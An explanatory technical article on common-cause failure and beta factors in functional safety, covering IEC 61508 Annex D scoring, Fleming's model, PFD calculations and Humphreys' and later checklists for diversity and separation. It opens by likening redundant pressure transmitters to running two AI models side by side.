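# Beta factors for common-cause failure in functional safety, and their use for redundant AI components

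## Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Common-cause failure (CCF) is the failure of two or more redundant components, at or near the same time, from a shared cause. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that are common-cause failures. Both terms come from functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm, such as the sensors, computers and valves that shut down a chemical plant. Engineers install redundant components so that a single failure does not disable a protection. How much this improves safety depends on how often the components fail together, which engineers usually quantify with β. Anyone who runs two AI models side by side, hoping that one will catch what the other misses, faces the same problem.

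### Two transmitters on one vessel

A vessel that holds gas under pressure might have a pressure transmitter that sends its reading to a small computer, the logic solver, which closes the inlet valve when the reading passes a limit. If the transmitter freezes at a normal reading, the valve stays open and the vessel may burst, so the designer adds a second transmitter. Each transmitter is then a channel, a component or chain of components that can carry out the safety function (here, the measuring part of it) on its own.

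The designer must also decide how the logic solver combines the readings. In MooN ("M out of N") voting, M of the N channels must work for the function to succeed. Under 1oo2 voting, either transmitter alone can close the valve. Under 2oo2 voting, both must agree, which reduces false alarms but leaves the vessel unprotected if either transmitter stops working. A 2oo3 arrangement needs a third transmitter but tolerates either one failed transmitter or one false alarm.

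Most of the risk comes from failures that nobody notices. When a transmitter's diagnostics raise an alarm, a technician can repair it within hours or days. But a transmitter stuck at a plausible value raises no alarm. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure because it disables the safety function and stays hidden until a test or a real demand. Plants therefore run proof tests, often once a year.

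If the two transmitters failed independently, both would very rarely be down at once, but they share a vessel, and probably a manufacturer and a maintenance crew, so a single event can disable both. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, teaching material by Rausand and Lundteigen at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives two examples for such a pair of sensors. A technician may miscalibrate both, or solids may plug the single tap through which both sense the pressure.

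Rausand and Lundteigen note that after almost five decades of analysis there is still no generally accepted definition of common-cause failure (CCF). The main international standard, IEC 61508, counts an event as a CCF only if it leads to failure of the whole system. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) drop that condition in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, a study of Norwegian oil and gas installations. They record a CCF even if one cause disables two of four channels and the other two maintain the function. Analysts usually exclude cascading failures, in which one component's breakdown overloads the next. Zio (2025) gives the North American blackout of 2003 as an example of a cascade, and the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant as an example of a common-cause failure.

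Failures that involve a shared part are harder to classify. Hauge and colleagues describe a plant where several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. This looked like a textbook CCF, but investigators found that all the valves drew power from one hydraulic unit, which a crew had recently overhauled, probably leaving air in the lines. The researchers concluded that an analyst should ideally model that unit as a separate component with its own failure rate. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) builds the same idea into its definition, limiting CCFs to dependent failures whose causes the analyst has not already modelled explicitly. β therefore covers only those remaining failures. Two analysts could properly use different values for the same pair of transmitters if only one has modelled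 the plugged tap separately.

### Root causes and coupling factors

A common-cause failure has a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the most basic reason for the failure, and correcting it would prevent a recurrence. The coupling factor is something the components share, such as a design, a room or a maintenance crew, that lets one cause affect them all. In the miscalibration case, the root cause might be a faulty reference gauge, and the coupling factor is that the same technician uses the gauge on both transmitters. A coupling factor allows a failure that would have affected one component to affect several, but as Hauge and colleagues point out, it does not trigger failures by itself.

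Engineers can reduce common-cause failures by removing a root cause or by weakening the coupling. Replacing the faulty gauge removes a root cause, which prevents single failures as well as double ones. Sending a different technician with a different gauge to the second transmitter weakens the coupling, so errors still happen but are less likely to affect both transmitters. Moving one transmitter to its own tap, or buying it from another manufacturer, also weakens the coupling.

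### Random and systematic failures

Much of the later dispute depends on the distinction between random hardware failures and systematic failures. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation, such as a hardened seal or a cracked solder joint. Nobody can say when a particular transmitter will fail, but across a large population such failures occur at a fairly steady rate, which engineers treat as predictable. A systematic failure comes from an error in specification, design, software, installation or operation, and it recurs whenever its conditions recur. For example, if a software error freezes a transmitter's reading when the temperature reaches exactly −20 °C, the reading will freeze every time that happens, and so will the reading of an identical transmitter beside it.

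Shared causes of failure are largely systematic. When Hauge and colleagues searched maintenance records for failures that could have spread to several components, they treated every such failure as having the properties of a systematic one, though not every systematic failure could spread. Analysts use β in calculations of random hardware failures, where it fits awkwardly because it represents events that are largely human mistakes.

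### Fleming's model

The beta factor came from nuclear power and probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the calculation of accident frequencies from event trees, fault trees and failure probabilities. A fault tree traces a failure back to the combinations of broken components that could produce it. An event tree starts with an initial upset and branches as each protection succeeds or fails. Idaho National Laboratory's *Internal Initiating Event Hazard Assessment for NGNP* reduces a PRA to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what follows if it does.

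*Common Cause Failure Modeling*, a NASA paper by Stott, Britton and colleagues, traces fault trees to Bell Laboratories' work on the Minuteman missile in 1961. The nuclear industry adopted the method in the 1970s, and the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 introduced event trees and the concept of "common mode" failure. The study's numbers for such failures were poor, and Joel Yellin of the Rand Corporation judged the validity of the procedure behind them "extremely weak".

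K. N. Fleming offered something simpler. The original report, Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*, dates from a year before the 1975 that later writers usually give for the model. It takes a component's total failure rate, λ, and splits it in two:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

Failures in the (1 − β)λ part affect only one channel, while those in the βλ part affect every channel at once. β can also be read as a conditional probability. If a technician finds that one of two transmitters has failed, β is the probability that the failure had a common cause, in which case the model implies that the other has failed too.

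β counts component failures, not events, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose each of two transmitters fails 100 times over a very long period, and β is 10%. Each fails alone 90 times and together with its twin 10 times. That makes 190 separate events, of which only 10, or about 5%, are shared.

Since β is a ratio, it can rise even when the plant becomes safer. If the manufacturer halves the independent failures in this example and the shared ones stay as they were, each transmitter fails 55 times instead of 100, but β rises from 10% to 18%. Judging whether a low β is good therefore requires knowing λ as well.

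The model's main attraction is that it needs the least data of any in its family, as Stott and colleagues observe, because the analyst has to estimate only one number beyond the independent failure rate. More elaborate models, such as those that use alpha factors, distinguish failures of two components from failures of three or four, and need records detailed enough to do so. Rausand and Lundteigen describe the beta factor as perhaps the most common approach across industries. It also serves as a common scale for other models. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, calibrated 31 failure models to the same pairwise beta factor before comparing repair policies under them.

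### From β to a probability of failure

IEC 61508 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems. For safety functions that are rarely needed, it measures performance by the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average probability that the function fails when needed. It divides PFDs into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one below. SIL 1 means a PFD between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and SIL 3 a PFD between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Designers calculate the PFD from random hardware failures. The standard addresses systematic failures mainly by prescribing working practices, such as reviews and tests.

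Let λ be each transmitter's rate of dangerous undetected failures, and suppose technicians test both transmitters every T hours and repair any faults they find. At time t after a test, the probability that a given transmitter has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is approximately λt when λt is small. Because the pressure may rise at any moment between tests, the PFD of a single transmitter is the average of λt from 0 to T, which is λT/2.

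For two independent transmitters, the probability that both have failed at time t is (λt)², which averages to (λT)²/3 over the test interval. Squaring the single-channel average gives (λT)²/4, which is too low because the two failure probabilities rise together and peak just before the next test.

Common-cause failures take out both transmitters together, so they act like the failures of one component with rate βλ, and they add βλT/2. With (1 − β)λ in place of λ in the independent part, the total for a 1oo2 pair is

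PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

Rausand and Lundteigen give this formula for identical channels and perfect tests. It ignores repair time and assumes that shared failures come from sudden shocks. When heat or vibration gradually wears both channels down, the average time that the function is unavailable depends on the voting arrangement and on how the wear proceeds.

Now let λ be 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure in about 114 years, and let T be 8,760 hours, which is one year.

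| Arrangement | PFD | Improvement on one channel | SIL band |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transmitter | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | – | 2 |
| Two, fully independent | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 171 times | 4 |
| Two, β = 1% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 times | 4 |
| Two, β = 5% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 18 times | 3 |
| Two, β = 10% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.5 times | 3 |

(A SIL applies to a whole safety function, valve and logic solver included, so the last column only indicates where the transmitters alone would fall.)

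If failures are independent, adding the second transmitter reduces the PFD 171-fold. If one failure in twenty is shared (β = 5%), nearly all of that gain disappears. Because the common-cause term is β times the PFD of a single channel, redundancy can't reduce the PFD by more than a factor of 1/β, which is 20 at β = 5% and 10 at β = 10%. The common-cause term exceeds the independent one when β is above roughly 2λT/3, which is only 0.6% in this example.

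Better transmitters and more frequent tests do not raise the ceiling on the benefit of redundancy, because they lower the PFD of a single channel as well as that of the pair. Adding a third transmitter, with any one of the three able to close the valve, would reduce the PFD to 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ if failures were independent. With β at 5%, it reduces the PFD only from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, which hardly justifies buying it. This small reduction is partly an artefact of the basic model, which assumes that every common cause disables every channel. In reality, some causes will disable two transmitters but not the third.

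A complete safety function behaves in much the same way. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a guide from a cross-industry group of users and suppliers, works through a shutdown system with three pressure transmitters voting 2oo3, a redundant logic solver and two valves voting 1oo2. It sets β at 10% for both the transmitters and the valves. Using the standard's fuller formulas, which include repair times and a separate β for failures detected by diagnostics, the guide calculates a PFD of 1.29 × 10⁻³, just short of SIL 3. Common-cause terms account for about 90% of that figure. Reducing β to 5% for the valves alone, with no change to the equipment, lowers the calculated PFD to about 8 × 10⁻⁴, which is within SIL 3.

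### Where the number should come from

The value of β matters a great deal, and engineers disagree about how to obtain it. IEC 61508 lets designers set it by judgement, scoring a system against a checklist of defences against shared causes. The argument for this is that common-cause failures are rare and a new design has no failure history. Nuclear analysts have mostly held that β and related parameters must be based on recorded events, which they pool across many plants. They are still refining the method, and *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines an approach that explicitly includes the causes of failures in the estimates. Others object to assigning a beta factor to design faults, especially software faults. They argue that a design fault is present in every copy from delivery, and that whether the copies fail together depends on whether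 the triggering conditions arise, which engineers cannot infer from a rate of hardware wear.

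## How IEC 61508 turns a checklist into a beta factor

Annex D of IEC 61508 Part 6, which gives guidance on applying the standard, contains a procedure for choosing β by scored judgement. The current version dates from 2010. An assessor answers a fixed list of questions about the redundant channels, adds up the points for each "yes", and looks up β in a table, where high scores correspond to low values of β.

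### The case for scoring

Engineers who favour scoring point out that data on shared failures are scarce. The 61508 Association's worked example uses a pressure transmitter with 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous undetected failures per hour. If β is 5%, a pair of these transmitters will suffer a hidden shared failure about once in 4,600 years. A plant with 100 such pairs would wait 46 years on average for the first one, and would need several to estimate β with any confidence. By then it would have replaced the transmitters and probably changed its maintenance contractor more than once. Records from other plants help, but they describe different layouts and crews. A designer who has to choose between one tap and two next month can't wait for more data.

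A fixed list also makes judgements comparable. Two engineers who put β at 3% and 8% have little to discuss unless they have answered the same questions, in which case they can find the answers that differ and check the cable trays or the training records. A regulator can do the same years later.

The checklist can also influence design, because an engineer can lower β by adding a defence, and each "no" answer identifies a possible improvement. A β taken from a handbook is the same whether or not the transmitters share a cabinet. However, the 61508 Association reports that it typically sees engineers use the most conservative values of β without proper evaluation.

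The procedure has spread well beyond the process industry. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, explains that railway standards require engineers to consider common-cause failures but give no method for quantifying them. Railway companies such as Alstom have therefore used the IEC 61508 method for years, and safety authorities and certification bodies recognise the standard. Govardhan Rao writes that engineers can apply the method widely without detailed failure data, but that it relies on generic assumptions and often produces conservative estimates, which can lead to unnecessary equipment and cost.

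### Questions and points

The checklist has 37 questions in eight groups, by the count of Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*. The groups are:

- separation of the channels
- diversity and redundancy
- complexity, maturity of the design and experience with it
- assessment, analysis and feedback of data
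- procedures and the human interface
- competence, training and safety culture
- control of the environment
- environmental testing

Some questions concern hardware, such as whether inputs and outputs have over-voltage protection. Many concern people, such as whether different people maintain the channels at different times and whether the designers have had documented training in the causes of common-cause failure. Sensors and final elements (the valves or other devices that act on the process) have one set of points and logic solvers have another, because some questions apply to only one group.

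Each "yes" earns points in column X, column Y, or both. The split reflects how much automatic diagnostics can improve that defence. Suppose heat is slowly damaging both transmitters on a vessel. One fails on Monday and the other would fail on Friday. If diagnostics raise an alarm on Monday, a technician can find the cause and save the second transmitter. This isn't possible if both transmitters fail at the same instant, or if the diagnostics don't detect that kind of failure.

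Annex D therefore has two beta factors. The ordinary β applies to dangerous undetected failures, and the assessor finds it from the plain total:

S = X + Y

A second factor, β_D, applies to dangerous failures that diagnostics detect. For this one the assessor increases the X points according to Z, a number for the quality of the diagnostics:

S_D = X(Z + 1) + Y

Z runs from 0 to 2 and depends on diagnostic coverage (the share of dangerous failures that the diagnostic tests catch) and on how often the tests run. For sensors and final elements with at least 99% coverage, Z is 2 if the tests run more often than every two hours, 1.5 if they run at least every two days and 1 if they run at least weekly. These values drop by 0.5 if coverage is only at least 90%, and by 1 if it is only at least 60%. Logic solvers need more frequent tests. With 99% coverage, Z is 2 for test intervals under a minute,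 1 for intervals up to five minutes and 0 for longer intervals. The first two values fall to 1.5 and 0.5 at 90% coverage, and to 1 and 0 at 60%.

A designer may use a Z above zero only if the response to an alarm will bring the plant to a safe state before the shared cause can affect every channel. An automatic shutdown on the first fault satisfies this condition. So does a formal system of work under which staff investigate each fault in time and shut the plant down if other channels may be at risk.

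The assessor then looks up S to find β, and S_D to find β_D, in the same table:

| Score (S or S_D) | Logic solver | Sensors and final elements |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to below 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to below 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |

The highest values in the table, 5% and 10%, are lower than engineers would normally use for a poorly defended system. According to the table's notes, this is because the designer will also have followed the rest of the standard, which should prevent many systematic failures. There is no good reason to treat 10% as the maximum for equipment that did not go through that process. The notes also advise against using values below the table's range because they would be difficult to justify.

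### Arrangements other than 1oo2

The table gives β for two channels of which one must work. For other arrangements the assessor multiplies the result by a modifier:

| Voting | Modifier |
|---|---|
| 1oo2 | 1 |
| 1oo3 | 0.5 |
| 2oo3 | 1.5 |
| 1oo4 | 0.3 |
| 2oo4 | 0.6 |
| 3oo4 | 1.75 |

These modifiers correct a fault in the basic beta-factor model, in which every shared cause is assumed to disable every channel. With β at 5%, the basic model put the PFD of three transmitters voting 1oo3 at 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. The modifier lowers this to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, less than half the value for the pair. The 2oo3 modifier raises the PFD, because the group fails if a shared cause disables any two of the three transmitters, and there are three such pairs.

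The 61508 Association's example shutdown system has three transmitters that vote 2oo3. The modifier for 2oo3 voting raises their β from 10% to 15% and their PFD from 2.36 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.44 × 10⁻⁴. The PFD of the whole safety function rises by only about 8.5%, to 1.40 × 10⁻³, because the valves contribute most of the total.

The two modifiers for three channels are not quite consistent with each other. Suppose a shared cause that disables two particular transmitters also disables the third with probability r. A 1oo3 arrangement fails only if all three fail, so its modifier should be r. A 2oo3 arrangement fails if any two fail, so its modifier should be 3 − 2r, because adding up the three pairs counts each triple failure three times instead of once. The 1oo3 modifier implies that r is 0.5, which would make the 2oo3 modifier 2, but a 2oo3 modifier of 1.5 implies that r is 0.75. This reasoning assumes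 that adding a third transmitter does not change how often the first two fail together, which may not hold in practice. Still, it suggests that 1.5 could be somewhat optimistic.

### A worked score

Now suppose that an assessor scores two identical pressure transmitters with 1oo2 voting. The model is new, so it earns nothing for experience, and using one model for both channels earns nothing for diversity. The assessor can answer "yes" to eight questions:

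| Defence in place | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tests to recognised standards for heat, vibration, interference and similar influences | 10 | 10 |
| Operation always within the tested range | 3 | 1 |
| Separate signal and power cables | 2 | 1 |
| Protection from over-voltage and over-current | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Full analysis of field failures, with feedback into the design | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Search of the failure analysis for shared causes, and their removal by design | 0 | 3 |
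| Training of maintainers in common-cause failure | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Limits on access by personnel | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **18** | **26** |

The plain score S is 44, one point below the boundary, so β is 10%. Environmental testing alone supplies 20 of the 44 points.

The assessor needs the diagnostic coverage to find β_D. In the 61508 Association's data, a transmitter has 8 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous detected failures per hour and 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous undetected failures per hour, so its coverage is about 62%. If the diagnostics run more often than every two hours and staff respond as the annex requires, Z is 1. S_D is then 18 × 2 + 26 = 62, which gives a β_D of 5%.

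The remaining step is to put both factors into the standard's formula for a 1oo2 arrangement:

PFD = 2[(1 − β_D)λ_DD + (1 − β)λ_DU]² t_CE t_GE + β_D λ_DD MTTR + β λ_DU(T/2 + MRT)

Here λ_DU and λ_DD are the undetected and detected failure rates, T is the interval between proof tests, and MTTR and MRT are the times needed to restore a channel after an alarm and after a failed proof test. The quantities t_CE and t_GE are average down times, one for a single channel and one for the pair. With annual tests and eight-hour repairs they come to about 1,693 and 1,131 hours. The three parts of the sum are then:

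- independent failures of both channels: 5.6 × 10⁻⁶
- shared failures that diagnostics detect: 3.2 × 10⁻⁷
- shared failures that stay hidden: 2.19 × 10⁻⁴

The total is 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, and undetected shared failures account for 97% of it. Detected ones make up almost half of the shared failures in this example but add little to the total, because technicians fix them within hours, while undetected ones last half a year on average. The diagnostics multiplier, the most elaborate part of the scoring, therefore has almost no effect on the result for equipment like this. Good diagnostics still reduce the PFD a great deal by moving failures from the undetected rate to the detected one.

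### What an extra defence buys

If the manufacturer now shows that the transmitter's designers have had documented training in common-cause failure, the transmitter gains 2 X points and 3 Y points. This raises S from 44 to 49 and lowers β from 10% to 5%. The training record alone therefore almost halves the calculated PFD, from 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

The project team then routes the two signal cables separately and adds a documented design review for common-cause failures. Each measure earns 3 points, which raises S to 55. Both are sensible, and separate routing could well prevent a double failure if a crane or a fire damages one cable tray. But β stays at 5%, because S has to reach 70 before β changes again, and the band after that is 50 points wide. β_D falls to 2%, but this has no visible effect on the PFD, which stays at 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

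In one of Annex D's examples, a logic solver with two identical channels scores 44.5, which gives a β of 5%, whereas a score of 45 would have given 2%.

The calculation gives the designer no reason to add a defence that leaves the score in the same band. Near a band boundary, one disputed answer can double the PFD, and if the safety function is also close to a SIL boundary, that answer can determine which SIL the designer claims. An assessor who knows the target will also know how many points are missing, and some of the questions are open to interpretation. For example, it isn't obvious when an analysis of field failures counts as full.

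Defenders of the method can reply that a defence still protects the plant even if it leaves β unchanged, and that nobody knows β well enough to distinguish 5% from 4.6%, so a finer scale would suggest precision that the judgements behind it lack. Neighbouring bands differ by a factor of 2 or 2.5, and other inputs to the calculation are about as uncertain. The 61508 Association's *Reliability*, a guide to fault-tolerant systems, warns that failure rates quite often lie up to three times above or below the norm, depending on the stresses at the site. When the Association's worked example allows for proof tests that miss 10% of the hidden faults in transmitters and 15% of those in valves, the PFD of the safety function rises from 1.40 × 10⁻³ to 3.39 × 10⁻³. Halving β for the valves has a smaller effect.

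This answers the complaint about wide bands well, but not the one about sharp boundaries. If nobody can tell 5% from 4.6%, nobody can tell a score of 44 from one of 45 either, yet the first gives a β of 10% and the second 5%. When a score lies within a few points of a boundary, designers could repeat the calculation with the next higher β and check that the safety function still reaches its target.

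Some defences are also better modelled directly than scored with points. If technicians test one transmitter each January and the other each July, and always test both after finding a fault in either, a hidden shared failure lasts at most six months instead of twelve. The 61508 Association's formula for staggered testing therefore divides the common-cause term by the number of channels, which halves it for a pair. The nearest equivalent in Annex D is a question on staggered maintenance, which is worth a few points and may not change β.

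### Where the points come from

Govardhan Rao and colleagues make the more basic complaint that the standard does not explain the basis for the values it assigns to the questions, or why it uses these particular defences. It refers only to two earlier sources, a 1987 paper by Humphreys and a 1996 AEA Technology report by Brand. Without the reasoning, nobody can work out how many points a question about a new technology should carry, or check whether environmental testing should get four times as many points as training for designers.

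Their proposed replacement has 70 questions in ten groups. The assessor rates the support from each group as high, medium or low, which adds 1, 5 or 10 points of susceptibility. β is the total divided by the maximum of 100, then multiplied by a ceiling set by the company's safety culture: 10% if it is strong, 20% if moderate and 30% if poor. In their example, the pressure sensors of a petrochemical protection system have high support from one group, medium from seven and low from two. The total is 56 and the safety culture is strong, so β is 5.6%.

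β still changes in steps here, though smaller ones. A group counts as high only if every answer earns full marks, so a single "no" among the 15 questions on separation would raise β from 5.6% to 6.0%, while going from 8 "yes" answers to 14 would not change it. The rating for safety culture can triple the result, and assessors will surely find it harder to agree on than the routing of a cable. The method is easier to extend than Annex D, as intended, but its weights also rest on judgement, and its developers had not yet evaluated it in industrial case studies.

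### An optional method for hardware

The contents list in SAI Global's *I.S. EN 61508-6:2010* (2010), the Irish edition of Part 6, marks Annex D as informative, meaning that it offers guidance and is not normative text that users must follow to claim compliance. Designers must allow for common-cause failures when they calculate a PFD, but the annex is only guidance, so they may estimate β in another way if they can justify it. Completing the checklist correctly does not prove that the resulting β is right.

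The annex also covers only hardware. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2010), which publishes the standard, describes the annex as a method for "hardware-related common cause failures". Suppose both transmitters contain the software error that freezes their readings at exactly −20 °C. They could score 125 points and get a β of 1%, but their readings would still freeze at the same time. Part 3 of the standard deals with such errors through requirements on how engineers develop and test software, and the score does not measure whether those requirements worked.

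Annex D gives numerical credit for defences against some systematic failures, although it leaves out software. Several questions in the checklist concern training, reviews and procedures, which mainly prevent human mistakes, and a mistake is a systematic cause even when the resulting failure is in hardware.

### The third edition

IEC has been revising the standard for several years. The draft of Part 6 that IEC (2025) circulated for a vote in March 2025 keeps Annex D as an informative annex on hardware. The draft still has scoring tables for sensors, final elements and logic solvers, and modifiers for higher redundancy. But its list of tables no longer includes the separate tables of Z values that were in the first edition of Part 6, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2000), so the new edition may credit diagnostics differently.

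The draft adds two methods for estimating β at a smaller scale, one for redundant devices on a printed circuit board and one for complex semiconductors. The existing questions suit neither case well. For example, two circuits on one chip can't be placed in separate cabinets, and they share the same silicon and often a power supply and a clock.

The draft also keeps an alternative to the beta factor that the 2010 edition already contains, the binomial failure rate model, or shock model. It assumes that shocks, such as voltage surges, strike the whole group at some rate, and that each of the N components then fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that a shock disables exactly k of them is

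C(N, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k components out of N. With three transmitters and p at 0.5, a shock disables exactly two of them 37.5% of the time and all three 12.5% of the time. The analyst can work out the effect of any voting arrangement from these figures instead of looking up a modifier. In this model p plays the part of r in the earlier calculation, so the values for 1oo3 and 2oo3 always agree with each other. The price is a second parameter to estimate, and data on partial failures are even harder to find than data on complete ones.

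The stronger change is in Part 2, which covers requirements for hardware and complete systems. The IEC (2025) draft adds a normative Annex E on common-cause failure analysis. Its headings cover the methodology, how common-cause failures propagate, the system architecture, the analysis itself and initiating events, with a non-exhaustive table of examples. Scoring would remain optional, but common-cause analysis would become a separate requirement. For the transmitters, a design team would have to look for events such as a plugged tap and trace what they could disable, whatever β it used.

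IEC registered the final text of Part 2 on 29 May 2026, and voting on the final drafts of both parts closed on 13 November. The official summary of changes to Part 2 (IEC, 2026) confirms that the common-cause requirements in Annex E remain. The summary for Part 6 (IEC, 2026) lists the methods for circuit boards and semiconductors as new, as the 2025 draft did. Both parts were still in development in mid-November 2026, and the third edition is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Assessors will keep using the 2010 tables until then.

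## How checklists credit diversity and separation

The IEC 61508 checklist descends from a shorter one that R. A. Humphreys developed with Rolls-Royce and Associates and published in 1987. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, trace its development from Humphreys through Brand's 1996 revision to the hardware procedure in the standard. Humphreys' table is simple enough to show where the points in such a checklist can come from. Like most later schemes, it credits both diversity (different technologies, designs or teams) and separation (distance between the channels), so the two credits can be compared.

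### Humphreys' eight factors

Humphreys picked out eight attributes of a system that reduce common-cause failures. The assessor gives the system a letter for each one, from A (worst) to E (best), looks up the scores and adds them:

β = (sum of the eight scores) / 51,000

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, give these scores:

| Factor | A | B | C | D | E |
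|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator interaction | 3,000 | 721 | 173 | 42 | 10 |
| Separation | 2,400 | 577 | 139 | 33 | 8 |
| Redundancy and diversity | 1,800 | 433 | 104 | 25 | 6 |
| Understanding of the design | 1,800 | 433 | 104 | 25 | 6 |
| Analysis | 1,800 | 433 | 104 | 25 | 6 |
| Environmental control | 1,800 | 433 | 104 | 25 | 6 |
| Safety culture | 1,500 | 360 | 87 | 21 | 5 |
| Environmental tests | 1,200 | 288 | 69 | 17 | 4 |
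| **Total** | **15,300** | **3,678** | **884** | **213** | **51** |
| **β** | **30%** | **7.2%** | **1.7%** | **0.4%** | **0.1%** |

(Redundancy and diversity also has two intermediate levels, which score 882 and 212.)

Bao and colleagues recalculated these numbers from Humphreys' derivation. The version that Rausand and Lundteigen reproduce has rounder scores, such as 1,750 instead of 1,800, and a divisor of 50,000, so the worst case is 30.2%. For the best case, Hauge and colleagues give a lower limit of 0.01%, which is probably a mistake, because the best scores in both versions of the table add up to 51, which gives 0.1%.

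Reliability engineers set the weights by judging how important each factor was. Humphreys then arranged the scores so that the highest and lowest values of β, 30% and 0.1%, matched values in the published literature. The ratio between these limits is 300, and each score is the one to its left divided by about 4.16, the fourth root of 300. The engineers' judgement therefore determines the relative sizes of the scores in column A, and the other columns follow by repeated division.

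This is a reasonable way to build a scale when data are scarce. Published values anchor both ends, and judgement is needed only to divide the range between them. But those values describe whole systems, and a system with a β of 30% presumably had several weaknesses. Measuring separation's contribution would require comparing systems that differed only in separation and had suffered enough shared failures to reveal a difference in β.

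### What one defence is worth

If a designer improves only diversity, from worst to best, the score falls by 1,794 and β drops about 3.5 percentage points, from 30% to 26.5%. The same improvement in separation lowers β by 4.7 points, and in operator interaction by 5.9. So using two completely different technologies hardly helps a system that has no other defences. This makes sense because diversity does little against a fire that destroys both channels or a crew that leaves both isolated after a test.

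Because the scores are added together, diversity always reduces β by the same 3.5 percentage points, but this reduction matters more when other defences are in place. If the other seven factors are at C, diversity takes β from 5.1% to 1.5%, which removes 70% of the common-cause failures, compared with 12% in the undefended system.

Because the scores are added, one bad grade can also dominate the total. Bao and colleagues scored eight identical processors in a reactor trip system, two in each of four separate divisions. For a hardware failure of all eight, they gave separation an E but understanding of the design an A, the worst grade. Understanding contributed 1,800 of the total score of 2,317, and the resulting β was 4.5%. For the two processors within one division, they used a β of 12.3%. The table gives the same value if separation and redundancy both drop to A and the other grades stay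 the same.

Shorthill and colleagues contrast this with an older method, in which an assessor gives each of 19 defences a value between 0 and 1, lower for stronger defences, and multiplies the values to get β. If 18 defences are almost absent, at 0.99 each, and one is strong, at 0.1, β is about 8%. Under this method, a single good defence removes about nine-tenths of the shared failures in a system with almost no others. Adding a twentieth defence to the list can only lower β. Shorthill and colleagues warn that the method may underpredict shared failures.

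Adding the credits for each defence fits better than multiplying them, because separation stops a fire but not a calibration error, and training does the reverse. Multiplying would be right if every shared cause had to get past every defence in turn.

### Later scoring schemes

Brand's revision, the Unified Partial Method, keeps eight factors that closely match Humphreys' and combines a weight and a score for each into a β. According to Hauge and colleagues, the British nuclear industry adopted it as its standard approach, but engineers in other sectors do not seem to know it well. Hauge and colleagues also point out that its factors are not independent. For example, a plant with a strong safety culture is likely to analyse its failures carefully too, so scoring both may count one strength twice.

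Two machinery standards use simpler checklists. IEC 62061 has six factors, and Rausand and Lundteigen expect many users to find it easier than IEC 61508, with values of β in about the same range. ISO 13849-1 does not convert its score into a β. According to Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines*, a design needs 65 of 100 points to pass. Separation earns 15 points and diversity 20, and a measure that is only partly in place earns nothing. The remaining measures total 65 points, including 25 for electromagnetic immunity and 15 for protection from over-voltage and over-pressure. A machine with neither separation nor diversity can therefore pass if it has all the other measures.

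BETAPLUS, another scoring model for β, allows partial credit. O'Reilly's *Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model* gives maximum scores in two columns for equipment with programmable electronics. When the two columns are added, separate signal cables earn up to 67 points. Channels on separate circuit boards earn up to 140, in separate racks up to 150, and in separate rooms or buildings up to 160. The steps from boards to buildings are oddly small, given that a fire in one cabinet could destroy both boards but would probably spare a channel in another building. For diversity, an electronic channel paired with a mechanical or pneumatic one earns up to 125 points, and a processor paired with hardwired electronics up to 95.

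Govardhan Rao and colleagues proposed a 70-question checklist in 2024. Its 33 new questions come from six published sources, including Humphreys' paper, and most concern people or programmable controllers. The checklist gives its ten groups of questions equal weight, although separation has 15 questions and diversity has 11. Raising separation or diversity from low to high support removes 9 of the 100 susceptibility points. This lowers β by 0.9 percentage points in a company with a strong safety culture and by 2.7 in one with a poor safety culture.

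The groups have equal weights but different numbers of questions, so some questions count for far more than others. Environmental testing has only two questions, so one "yes" raises it from low to medium support, while separation needs eight "yes" answers for the same rise. "Not applicable" also counts as a "yes". In the worked example, the pressure sensors get full marks for separation even though four of the 15 answers are "not applicable".

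| Method | Result | Separation | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humphreys | β of 0.1% to 30% | 16% of the total weight | 12%, including redundancy |
| IEC 61508, Annex D | β of 1% to 10% for sensors | 5 of 37 questions | 9 of 37 questions, including redundancy |
| ISO 13849-1 | Pass at 65 of 100 points | 15 points | 20 points |
| BETAPLUS | β | Up to 227 points | Up to 125 points for different technologies |
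| 70-question proposal | β of 1% to 30% | 9 of 100 points | 9 of 100 points |

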